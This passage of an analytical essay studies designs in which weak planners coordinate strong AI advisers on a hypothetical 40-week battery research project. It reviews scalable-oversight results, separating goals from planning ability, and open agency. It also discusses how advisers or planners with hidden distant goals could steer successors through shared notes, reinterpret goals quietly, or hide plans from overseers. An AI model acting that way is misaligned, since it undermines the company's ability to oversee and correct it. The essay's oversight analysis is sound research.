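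Good advice therefore didn't make up for a weak model in charge. In *Multi-Agents* (2026), Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reached a similar conclusion from a less successful attempt. Cognition let SWE-1.5, a small and very fast model, consult Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 whenever a task became difficult. SWE-1.5 was poor at recognising when it needed help and deciding what to ask, and its own ability limited the quality of the result. A stronger successor did better, though still not as well as Cognition wanted. The arrangement worked well when both models were among the strongest available, but in that case the model in charge was not a weak one.

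Yan thinks training could fix this. In the meantime, Cognition has built Devin Fusion, which reverses the roles. One of the strongest models plans and makes the difficult decisions, while cheaper models write the code (AI Engineer, 2026, summarizing a conference talk by Yan). Yan reported a 40% saving. Cursor also uses its strongest models to plan, so at least two companies have decided against a cheap planner despite having commercial reasons to use one.

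These experiences probably don't contradict ToolOrchestra's success. A planner that passes an exam question to GPT-5 has handed over everything that matters, because the question doesn't depend on earlier work. In a long project, the planner has to notice partway through that a new question has come up. Yan lists as an open problem how a worker can pass on a discovery that should change what other workers are doing. The corrosion report has to convey this kind of discovery.

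A company could help the planner notice when a result affects another task by asking a strong model about every report. At 50 reports a week, the company could afford this. The planner would then only need to understand the answer and decide whether to believe it.

### Judging a report it could not have written

Research on how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system, known as scalable oversight, has tested something close to this decision. In one common set-up, consultancy, a strong model argues for an answer and a weaker judge questions it before deciding. In another, debate, two strong models argue for opposite answers. A planner that questions one worker about its recommendation is using consultancy.

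*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several experiments in which judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate. The consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. When people played the consultant, many of the judge's mistakes happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. One of the experiments, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), used language models as both judges and debaters. Debate again beat consultancy, but judges were not significantly more accurate with debate than when they answered alone, without seeing the article that the questions were about. The judges may have gained little from the strong models' help.

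The same experiment gave some evidence that judges become more accurate as the debaters become more capable. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) is less encouraging about overseers that are weaker than the systems they oversee. It measures ability by Elo ratings, a chess scale on which a player with a 400-point lead should score about 91% against the weaker player. It considers a chain of oversight: a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then counts as trusted and oversees the next. With a gap of 400 points, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% in a debate game, but 13.5% in Mafia (a game about identifying hidden liars), 10.0% at catching backdoors in code and 9.4% in a wargame. The chances were lower still when the overseen systems were stronger. Both results can be right, because in a debate the model arguing for the truth also gets stronger.

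These experiments are harder than the electrolyte search in one way, because a worker with a two-hour horizon has little reason to mislead the planner, and if its advice is usually honest, a planner that believes it will usually be right. They are easier in another way, because the judge knows that there is a question and what the possible answers are, while the planner in week 6 has only a report about a few cells.

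The company could still borrow an idea from debate. After the corrosion report, it could have one worker argue for giving up the solvent family and another for keeping it. Each would have a reason to mention evidence the other left out, such as possible contamination.

The planner might also need only a narrower kind of judgement. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of scalable oversight, notes many cases in which feedback from small, specialised checking models improved a strong model in some respect. In the electrolyte search, the plan record could list the assumptions behind each group of tasks, such as that the solvents stay stable when warm. A small model might reliably spot a report that contradicts one of them. This would have caught the corrosion if someone had listed the assumption it contradicted.

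### Which mistakes can later re-planning repair?

If the planner is right 90% of the time when it decides whether to keep or drop a line of work, it will make five mistakes on average over 50 independent decisions. The chance that it makes none is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

This may be less serious than it sounds, because a re-planner can reverse its decisions. If it keeps a line of work that it should have dropped, the line goes on producing bad results, and those results give the planner another chance to drop it. Suppose each bad line uses ten tasks a week and the planner reviews it weekly with the same 90% accuracy. The mistake will then last 1.1 weeks on average, so five such mistakes would waste about 56 of the project's 2,000 tasks.

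Dropping a good line is harder to repair, because the project stops collecting the evidence that would expose the mistake. Reviewing the plan more often can make this mistake more likely. If only one line leads to a good electrolyte and a planner with 90% accuracy reviews it weekly for 20 weeks, the line has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of surviving every review. At 98% accuracy, the chance is about 67%.

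The company can improve these odds without a better planner. If the planner drops a line only after two bad reviews in a row, the good line's chance of surviving 20 weeks rises from 12% to about 84%, though a bad line lasts a little over a week longer. The company could also reserve a few tasks each month for reopening dropped lines.

Reopening a line doesn't bring back lost time. If the planner recognises the right solvent only in week 34, it is too late to charge a cell 1,000 times. The planner also can't recover a detail that nobody recorded, or a sample that somebody threw away because the line was closed.

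All these figures assume that the planner's errors are independent from one review to the next. A planner that doesn't understand why the corrosion matters in week 6 will probably not understand it in week 7 either. This one mistake could waste all 1,400 remaining solvent tasks, 25 times as many as the five independent mistakes above. The 84% would also fall, because the second bad review might repeat the error in the first.

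A reviewer that starts afresh may prevent some of these repetitions. Yan reports that Cognition's reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin submits, about 58% of them severe. The reviewer works best when it hasn't seen the coding agent's earlier context, even if both agents use the same model. This helps with mistakes caused by a cluttered or misleading context, but if the planner lacks the chemistry knowledge, a fresh copy will lack it too.

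### When the advisers become the planner

The company could avoid most of these mistakes by having the weak planner do whatever the strong workers recommend, but then the workers would do the planning and the trusted model would only pass on their decisions. Although no single call to a strong model would last more than two hours, together the calls would determine every subgoal for 40 weeks.

Some of the small coordinators already come close to this. In TRINITY, the larger models write the plans and decide when an answer is finished, while the coordinator chooses only which model is called next and in what role. Nielsen and colleagues gave the Conductor more to do, but as training went on, it too learned to prompt larger models for plans.

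Efforts to improve performance have the same effect. Yan found that the weaker model did better when it asked broad questions such as "what should I do?" and sent its whole context, and when the stronger model gave unrequested guidance. Both practices let the stronger model decide which question is important. They also show it the whole project, so it is no longer a worker with a narrow view.

Training the planner on results would also encourage it to defer to the workers. If their recommendations are right 95% of the time, a planner that always follows them is right 95% of the time too. A planner that accepts 90% of the good recommendations and rejects 60% of the bad ones is right only 88.5% of the time, so training would teach it to stop objecting. The company would then lose the rare objections that matter most, just as it would if it removed a human reviewer.

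A planner can give advice a lot of weight and still keep some independence. Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the documentation for the company's version of this arrangement, suggests telling the weaker model to give the advice "serious weight" but depart from it if a step fails in practice or a source contradicts a specific claim. If the model's own evidence points the other way, it should raise the conflict with the adviser before changing course. These rules suit programming, where a bad step often fails within minutes. Advice to spend ten weeks on a new solvent may not fail until the ten weeks are over, so the planner would have almost no grounds for departing from it before then.

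As with a human approver, the share of recommendations that the planner accepts doesn't settle who is planning. The company would learn more by changing one part of the system at a time:

| Change | If the planner is still planning | If the advisers are planning |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the planner with a script that accepts every recommendation | The project does worse | Little changes |
| Replace the advising model with an equally good one from another developer | The main subgoals stay much the same | The subgoals change with the adviser |
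| Mix flawed recommendations with sound ones | The planner rejects many more of the flawed ones | It accepts both at about the same rate |
| Give the planner the corrosion report without any advice | It stops the solvent tasks or asks what the report affects | It keeps sending them out |

The script is a weak test when the advice is almost always right, because even an excellent judge would rarely have anything to correct. Planting flaws in the advice solves this, but only if a planner of this ability could be expected to find them. Two equally good advisers may also honestly disagree about solvents, so the second test needs several projects or several copies of one project.

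In an experiment that resembles the first test, Nielsen and colleagues trained a Conductor with 3 billion parameters alongside the 7-billion one. Both learned to choose the same larger models equally often, but the 7-billion version scored higher on LiveCodeBench, apparently because it wrote better instructions. It therefore seems to have contributed its own skill at describing tasks, but it never had to overrule an adviser.

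If the tests showed that the advisers were planning, the arrangement might still be safer than one strong model running for 40 weeks. Each call ends after giving its advice, and the adviser in Anthropic's version has no tools, so it can act only through what the weaker model does next. The weaker model could refuse anything that broke a simple rule, such as a limit on outside laboratory time. But every new call to the adviser reads the full record, including earlier advice. If the advising model did have a distant goal, each call could continue what earlier calls had started, without any memory of its own.

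Somebody at the company could read the advice to look for this, but with some advising models, Anthropic encrypts the advice so that the weaker model can read it and the customer can't. A company using one of these models would see its planner change direction without seeing the advice that led it to do so.

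## Can goals and planning ability be kept in separate parts?

When a weak model holds the project goal and a stronger one suggests what to do next, the goal and most of the planning ability are already in different parts. The company could go further by keeping the goal as a page of text and starting a strong model only when it needs a plan, then closing it an hour later. Perhaps no part of the system would then have both a distant goal and the means to pursue it.

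owencb (2024), in *Decomposing Agency*, analyses agency into four components. An agent has goals. It has situational awareness, an understanding of the parts of the world that matter to those goals. It has planning capacity, the ability to choose actions that serve the goals. And it has implementation capacity, the ability to act. Somebody who wants a cup of tea knows where the kettle is, works out that they should go downstairs and put it on, and has legs to get there. In a person these components may be hard to pull apart, but in many everyday arrangements different people supply them.

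| Arrangement | What the helper supplies | Everyday case | In the electrolyte search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning adviser | Planning | A coach or therapist | The company describes the corrosion and asks a model for a plan |
| Planning oracle | Planning and situational awareness | A doctor who runs tests and prescribes home treatment | A model reads all the reports, and the company does what it recommends |
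| Agentic tool | Capacity to act, with some planning and local knowledge | An employee who builds a website to a brief | A worker runs some tests and deals with faulty cells itself |
| Autonomous agent | Everything except the goal | An executor carrying out a will | A model runs the search for 40 weeks on the company's behalf |

owencb notes that a good deal of the discussion of aligned superintelligence seems to presume the last arrangement. For a re-planner, the choice between an adviser and an oracle is also important. An adviser can respond to the corrosion only if somebody at the company notices it and mentions it. An oracle can find it in the reports, but then the oracle knows more about the project than the company does, and the company will have trouble checking its advice. The party that holds the goal doesn't even need to be able to think. In one of owencb's examples it is a firm,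 in the sense of a legal entity, whose board of directors does the thinking and whose formal actions follow from the board's decisions. A battery company that approved every plan from its oracle would be in much the same position.

### Can something plan without wanting anything?

owencb describes planning capacity as a function. Its inputs are a goal and a description of a situation, and its output is an action that would serve the goal reasonably well. Google Maps does this for journeys, and it has no interest in whether anybody arrives. People can also plan for goals they don't have. A homeowner can work out how she would break into her own house, then use the answer to choose better locks.

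These examples show that planning for a goal is different from having it, but neither example is much like a powerful research planner. The map can plan only journeys, and the homeowner has many goals of her own, which she sets aside for a few minutes. owencb partly shares this doubt, because it may be hard in practice to build strong, general planning ability without accidentally including something goal-directed, whose ulterior motives would distort the plans. People may also worry that a developer has put such motives in on purpose.

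An ulterior motive is different from an ordinary bias. A friend who would never suggest breaking the law gives biased advice, but owencb thinks this kind of bias is unlikely to turn into power-seeking. Similarly, a planner that always favoured familiar solvents might waste weeks of the electrolyte search, but it would have no reason to hide anything from the company.

Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, is more confident that goals and planning ability can be separated. Animals that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants, so every mental ability that evolved served survival and reproduction. Training selects model parameters for how well they perform tasks, not for the model's own survival. He compares this to breeding dogs and cattle for usefulness. He expects AI systems to show "responsive agency" by default, applying their intelligence when somebody gives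 them a task or a role.

Drexler also lists ways a system could come to pursue goals anyway, including reinforcement learning, imitation of goal-directed people in the training text, economic pressure, and designs that maintain a goal over time. He calls this "contingent agency" because it depends on choices that developers could make differently. A re-planner could easily meet several of these conditions. The company wants the design because it maintains a goal, and developers may well have trained the model on the results of whole tasks. For this kind of system, Drexler's argument is more useful as a list of things to avoid than as a reason to expect no goals.

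### The open agency model

A whole project can use the same separation. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler contrasts two pictures of advanced AI. A unitary agent has its own goals, makes plans that may be hidden inside it, and carries them out. In an open agency, several models receive the goal as a prompt and propose different plans. Other models compare and criticise the proposals, and people use their assessments to choose a plan. Specialised agents then carry it out in small steps, with budgets and deadlines, while separate systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan.

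An open agency divides work into roles, but one extremely capable model could fill every role. As Drexler writes, "division of labor does not imply division of competence". This partly answers Soares's dilemma about splitting a system, because an open agency can keep the intelligence that he expected a split system to lose. But it may then contain many powerful pieces, and its safety depends on how they fit together.

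*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's later synthesis of his work, adds two reasons for confidence. First, systems need a shared improper goal to collude, and this design gives them opposing jobs as competitors, critics and monitors. Second, each plan includes arrangements for revising it, so people don't have to overcome a planner's resistance to changing course.

One reader of Drexler's earlier post pointed out that developers can also give a unitary agent a budget and a deadline, so the benefit of bounded tasks doesn't depend on separating the roles. The same reader doubted that a prompt makes the whole system's goals easy to change. Corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies all have many parts, and their goals can be notoriously hard to change. If the company switched its target to fast charging in week 25, a new planner would read the new goal at once, but the critics'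 checklists, the workers' standard instructions and the cells already on test would still be suited to long life.

Another reader argued that choosing among proposals conveys very little about what people want. Somebody who could pick the best of four billion plans would supply only 32 bits of information, the equivalent of four characters of text, while a plan for an advanced task contains thousands. If the electrolyte company picks one of three plans every week for 40 weeks, its choices amount to

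40 × log₂ 3 ≈ 63 bits,

or about eight characters. The models determine everything else. This understates the company's influence, because a single bit can stop the project. Still, the company would convey far more by explaining what was wrong with the plans it rejected. The reader suggested something similar, in which people give feedback on a long series of drafts.

### A planner that closes after each review

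The company could add these ideas to the program that starts a fresh planner every Monday. The planner reads the written goal and the plan record, proposes several plans for the coming week instead of one task list, explains where each is meant to lead, and shuts down. Critics comment on the plans, the company picks one, and the program sends that plan's tasks to workers. The planner in week 7 may think about all 34 remaining weeks, but this takes it only an hour.

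If the company replaced the planning model in week 20 with an equally good one from another developer, the new model could read the record and carry on. If the company kept the model but lost the record, the project would more or less have to start again. The project therefore persists mainly through the record and the goal, along with the cells on test, the signed contracts and the program that starts a new planner every Monday. Drexler describes this kind of arrangement as having continuity of knowledge without continuity of a "self".

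Shutting down a planner erases its memory of the project, but the next planner is the same model, with the same parameters and therefore the same tendencies. If training gave the model an ulterior motive, the next planner will start with that motive too.

A written goal doesn't have to stay fixed. owencb suggests that it could include instructions for when to consult something beyond the document, much as an employer tells a subordinate when to come back with questions. The company might ask planners to check with it if the main customer's needs change or if no promising solvents are left. A planner that learned in week 25 about the demand for fast charging would then refer the question to people.

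A larger difficulty is that planners have to interpret the goal. The company's 1,000-charge target didn't mention temperature, and the solvents corrode only in warm cells. Suppose the planner in week 7 adds a note to the record: "The target applies to cells kept cool." The goal's text hasn't changed, but the 1,400 tasks on the corroding solvents now seem worthwhile again, and every later planner will read the note alongside the goal. If the company intends the battery for cars in hot countries, the project is now working toward the wrong target. Letting planners interpret the goal can therefore matter as much as letting them edit it.

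For this reason, the company might give different parts of the record different rules:

| Part of the record | Who can add to it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The goal, and limits such as the one on outside laboratory time | The company | The company |
| Interpretations of the goal | Planners, as questions | The company, by answering them |
| Workers' reports | The worker that did the task | Nobody |
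| Reasons for and against each plan | Planners and critics | Nobody, though later planners can add that they disagree |
| Which lines of research are open | The program, after the company picks a plan | The company, by picking another plan |

These rules would stop a planner from deleting the corrosion report or quietly redefining the target, but it could still write something misleading in the parts it can add to.

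### Could one planner steer the next?

These planners can influence their successors without intending to, like the planning calls that advised each other to keep reports short. Suppose each planner rewrites a summary of the project and omits 5% of the remaining findings that count against the current plan. After 20 rewrites, only about 36% of the unfavourable findings from the first week remain (0.95²⁰). If each planner instead wrote a new summary from the workers' original reports, it would still miss about 5% of the unfavourable findings, but the losses would not accumulate.

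Deliberate steering requires a motive that extends beyond the review. A planner rewarded in training only for getting its own list approved probably has little reason to influence next week's planner. But planners that shared a distant goal could pursue it through their notes, much as successive calls to an adviser could. The argument that a proposer and a critic have opposing jobs doesn't fully cover this case, because the planners in weeks 7 and 8 have the same job and the second depends on the first one's notes. The company could alternate between models from different developers, or assign a critic to check the record for claims that the workers' reports don't support.

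Designers could also limit what planners can write. If a planner could only mark each of ten lines of research as open, paused or closed, it would have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible messages, or about 16 bits, which leaves little room for a hidden plan. A 2,000-character note could contain almost anything. But the restricted format would also discard context, such as the fact that a cell turned brown in week 2.

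Writing everything in plain English does not solve the problem. Drexler agrees that human language doesn't ensure that people can understand what AI systems tell each other. He expects that other AI systems could explain such messages, but thinks it unwise to rely on this. He thinks people need to understand the proposals more than the process that produced them. That is reasonable for a single decision, but over 40 weeks each proposal depends on what earlier planners wrote, so people who understand only this week's proposal may miss how the record led to it.

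### What kind of agency is left?

Long-horizon agency could return because the whole system steers toward a distant goal, because training rewarded some part for foresight, or because some part has distant goals of its own. Separating goals from planning ability isn't meant to prevent the first of these. For example, a company might keep a written goal and start a planner every Monday because it wants its project to find another route when the solvents it is testing fail.

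Separating goals from planning also doesn't determine how developers trained the planner. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) discusses the boundary between a model and the software around it, which controls memory, permissions, when to stop and similar functions. That boundary describes how the system runs, so developers could have trained the model with text prediction, reinforcement learning or both. A company that shut down its planner every Monday could still be using a model trained with rewards for the results of long tasks.

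The design helps most with distant goals, mainly by making them harder to act on. A planner with a secret aim would have no memory of starting a scheme unless it left a trace in a record that others can read. It also could not carry out its plan itself, and the company might choose a different plan. But changing the planner's written goal would not remove a different goal it had learned in training.

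### Managed parts, and the pressure to merge them

The difference between managed and unmanaged agency helps explain why this design is attractive and why it might not last. A managed part serves another agent's goals within limits, and that agent can block some of its options or change it without its consent. An unmanaged part is free to pursue its own preferences. Most cases are somewhere in between. Suppose somebody wants caffeine and decides to get coffee, but the coffee machine is broken. They can switch to tea, and it would be a nuisance if the part of their mind that was after coffee kept pushing to go to the coffee shop.

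In the electrolyte search, the planner should manage the solvent family the way the caffeine drinker manages the plan to get coffee, dropping it when something else would serve the goal better. The company wants to manage the planner the same way. A planner that closes every week, can't edit the goal and can't act on its own plans is very closely managed.

Close management may make the planner worse at its job. A proponent of the distinction argues that measures to block a few unwanted thoughts or actions usually block many useful ones too, so a closely managed part can't rely on its own thinking. This argument is based on personal observation, not experiments. The proposed alternative is to select parts that value honesty and accept correction, then give them more freedom. Carlsmith's planner, which values following instructions safely, would be a good candidate if developers could reliably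 produce one. The proponent expects less managed AI systems to outmanoeuvre closely managed ones by default.

One drawback of close management is the need to reread the record. If workers' reports averaged 2,000 characters, the record would grow by 100,000 characters a week. A planner that ran continuously would have read 3.9 million characters by the last weekly review. Forty new planners that each read the whole record to date would read 78 million in total, 20 times as much. The company could use summaries to reduce the reading, at the risk of losing the brown cell. But fresh starts also have benefits, since Lin found that Cursor's agents drifted when they ran for too long.

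The planner's unwritten understanding is harder to replace. *Decomposing Agency* leaves open how much good software could make it easier to pass context between parts. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* stresses that whatever crosses the boundary has to become text or something similar. In a brain, the systems that control action have continuous access to signals about confidence and error. In the electrolyte design, next week's planner will learn how unsure this week's planner was only if the record has a place for that uncertainty and this week's planner fills it in accurately.

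Some combinations of parts may also work badly. A reader of *Decomposing Agency* pointed out that capable agents make plans to improve their own knowledge, and that what they need to know depends on their goals. In week 6, for example, the best plan might begin by repeating the corrosion test with a clean sample. A separate planner can propose this after reading the goal, but the reader expected parts that developed together to work better than an arbitrary combination.

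*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that poor software around a model can make it seem less capable than it is, so that a minor improvement to the software suddenly releases abilities that nobody has evaluated. Suppose the company tested its planner with a one-page record and found that it could barely plan a month ahead. If an engineer later let the planner read the full reports, that result might no longer apply.

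Human choices also take time. When a reader of Drexler's post worried that an open agency would be too slow, another replied that AI models could evaluate the proposals, so the system could run in real time using perhaps 10 to 20 times as much computing power. That would solve the speed problem, but people would no longer choose the plans and would only supply the preferences that the models use to evaluate them.

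*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes two directions developers could take. They can keep control with people and institutions, who may come to rely too much on the system's advice or let it persuade them. Or they can let the model learn to manage its own memory, decisions and adaptation, which may make it more robust where it gets plenty of feedback, but also harder to constrain or audit.

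Drexler thinks that merging planning, decisions, execution and auditing into one opaque process would be a disadvantage on large projects, and that any gain in simplicity would be illusory. This is convincing for drug development, where regulators expect to see who decided what. A battery company has fewer outsiders to satisfy, and it could merge the parts through a series of sensible improvements. In March, it might let the planner keep its context for a month so that it has less to reread. In May, it might let the planner send out urgent tasks without waiting for Monday, and by July the planner might be writing the company's progress reports. The goal would still be on its own page, but one long-running system would be doing nearly everything else.
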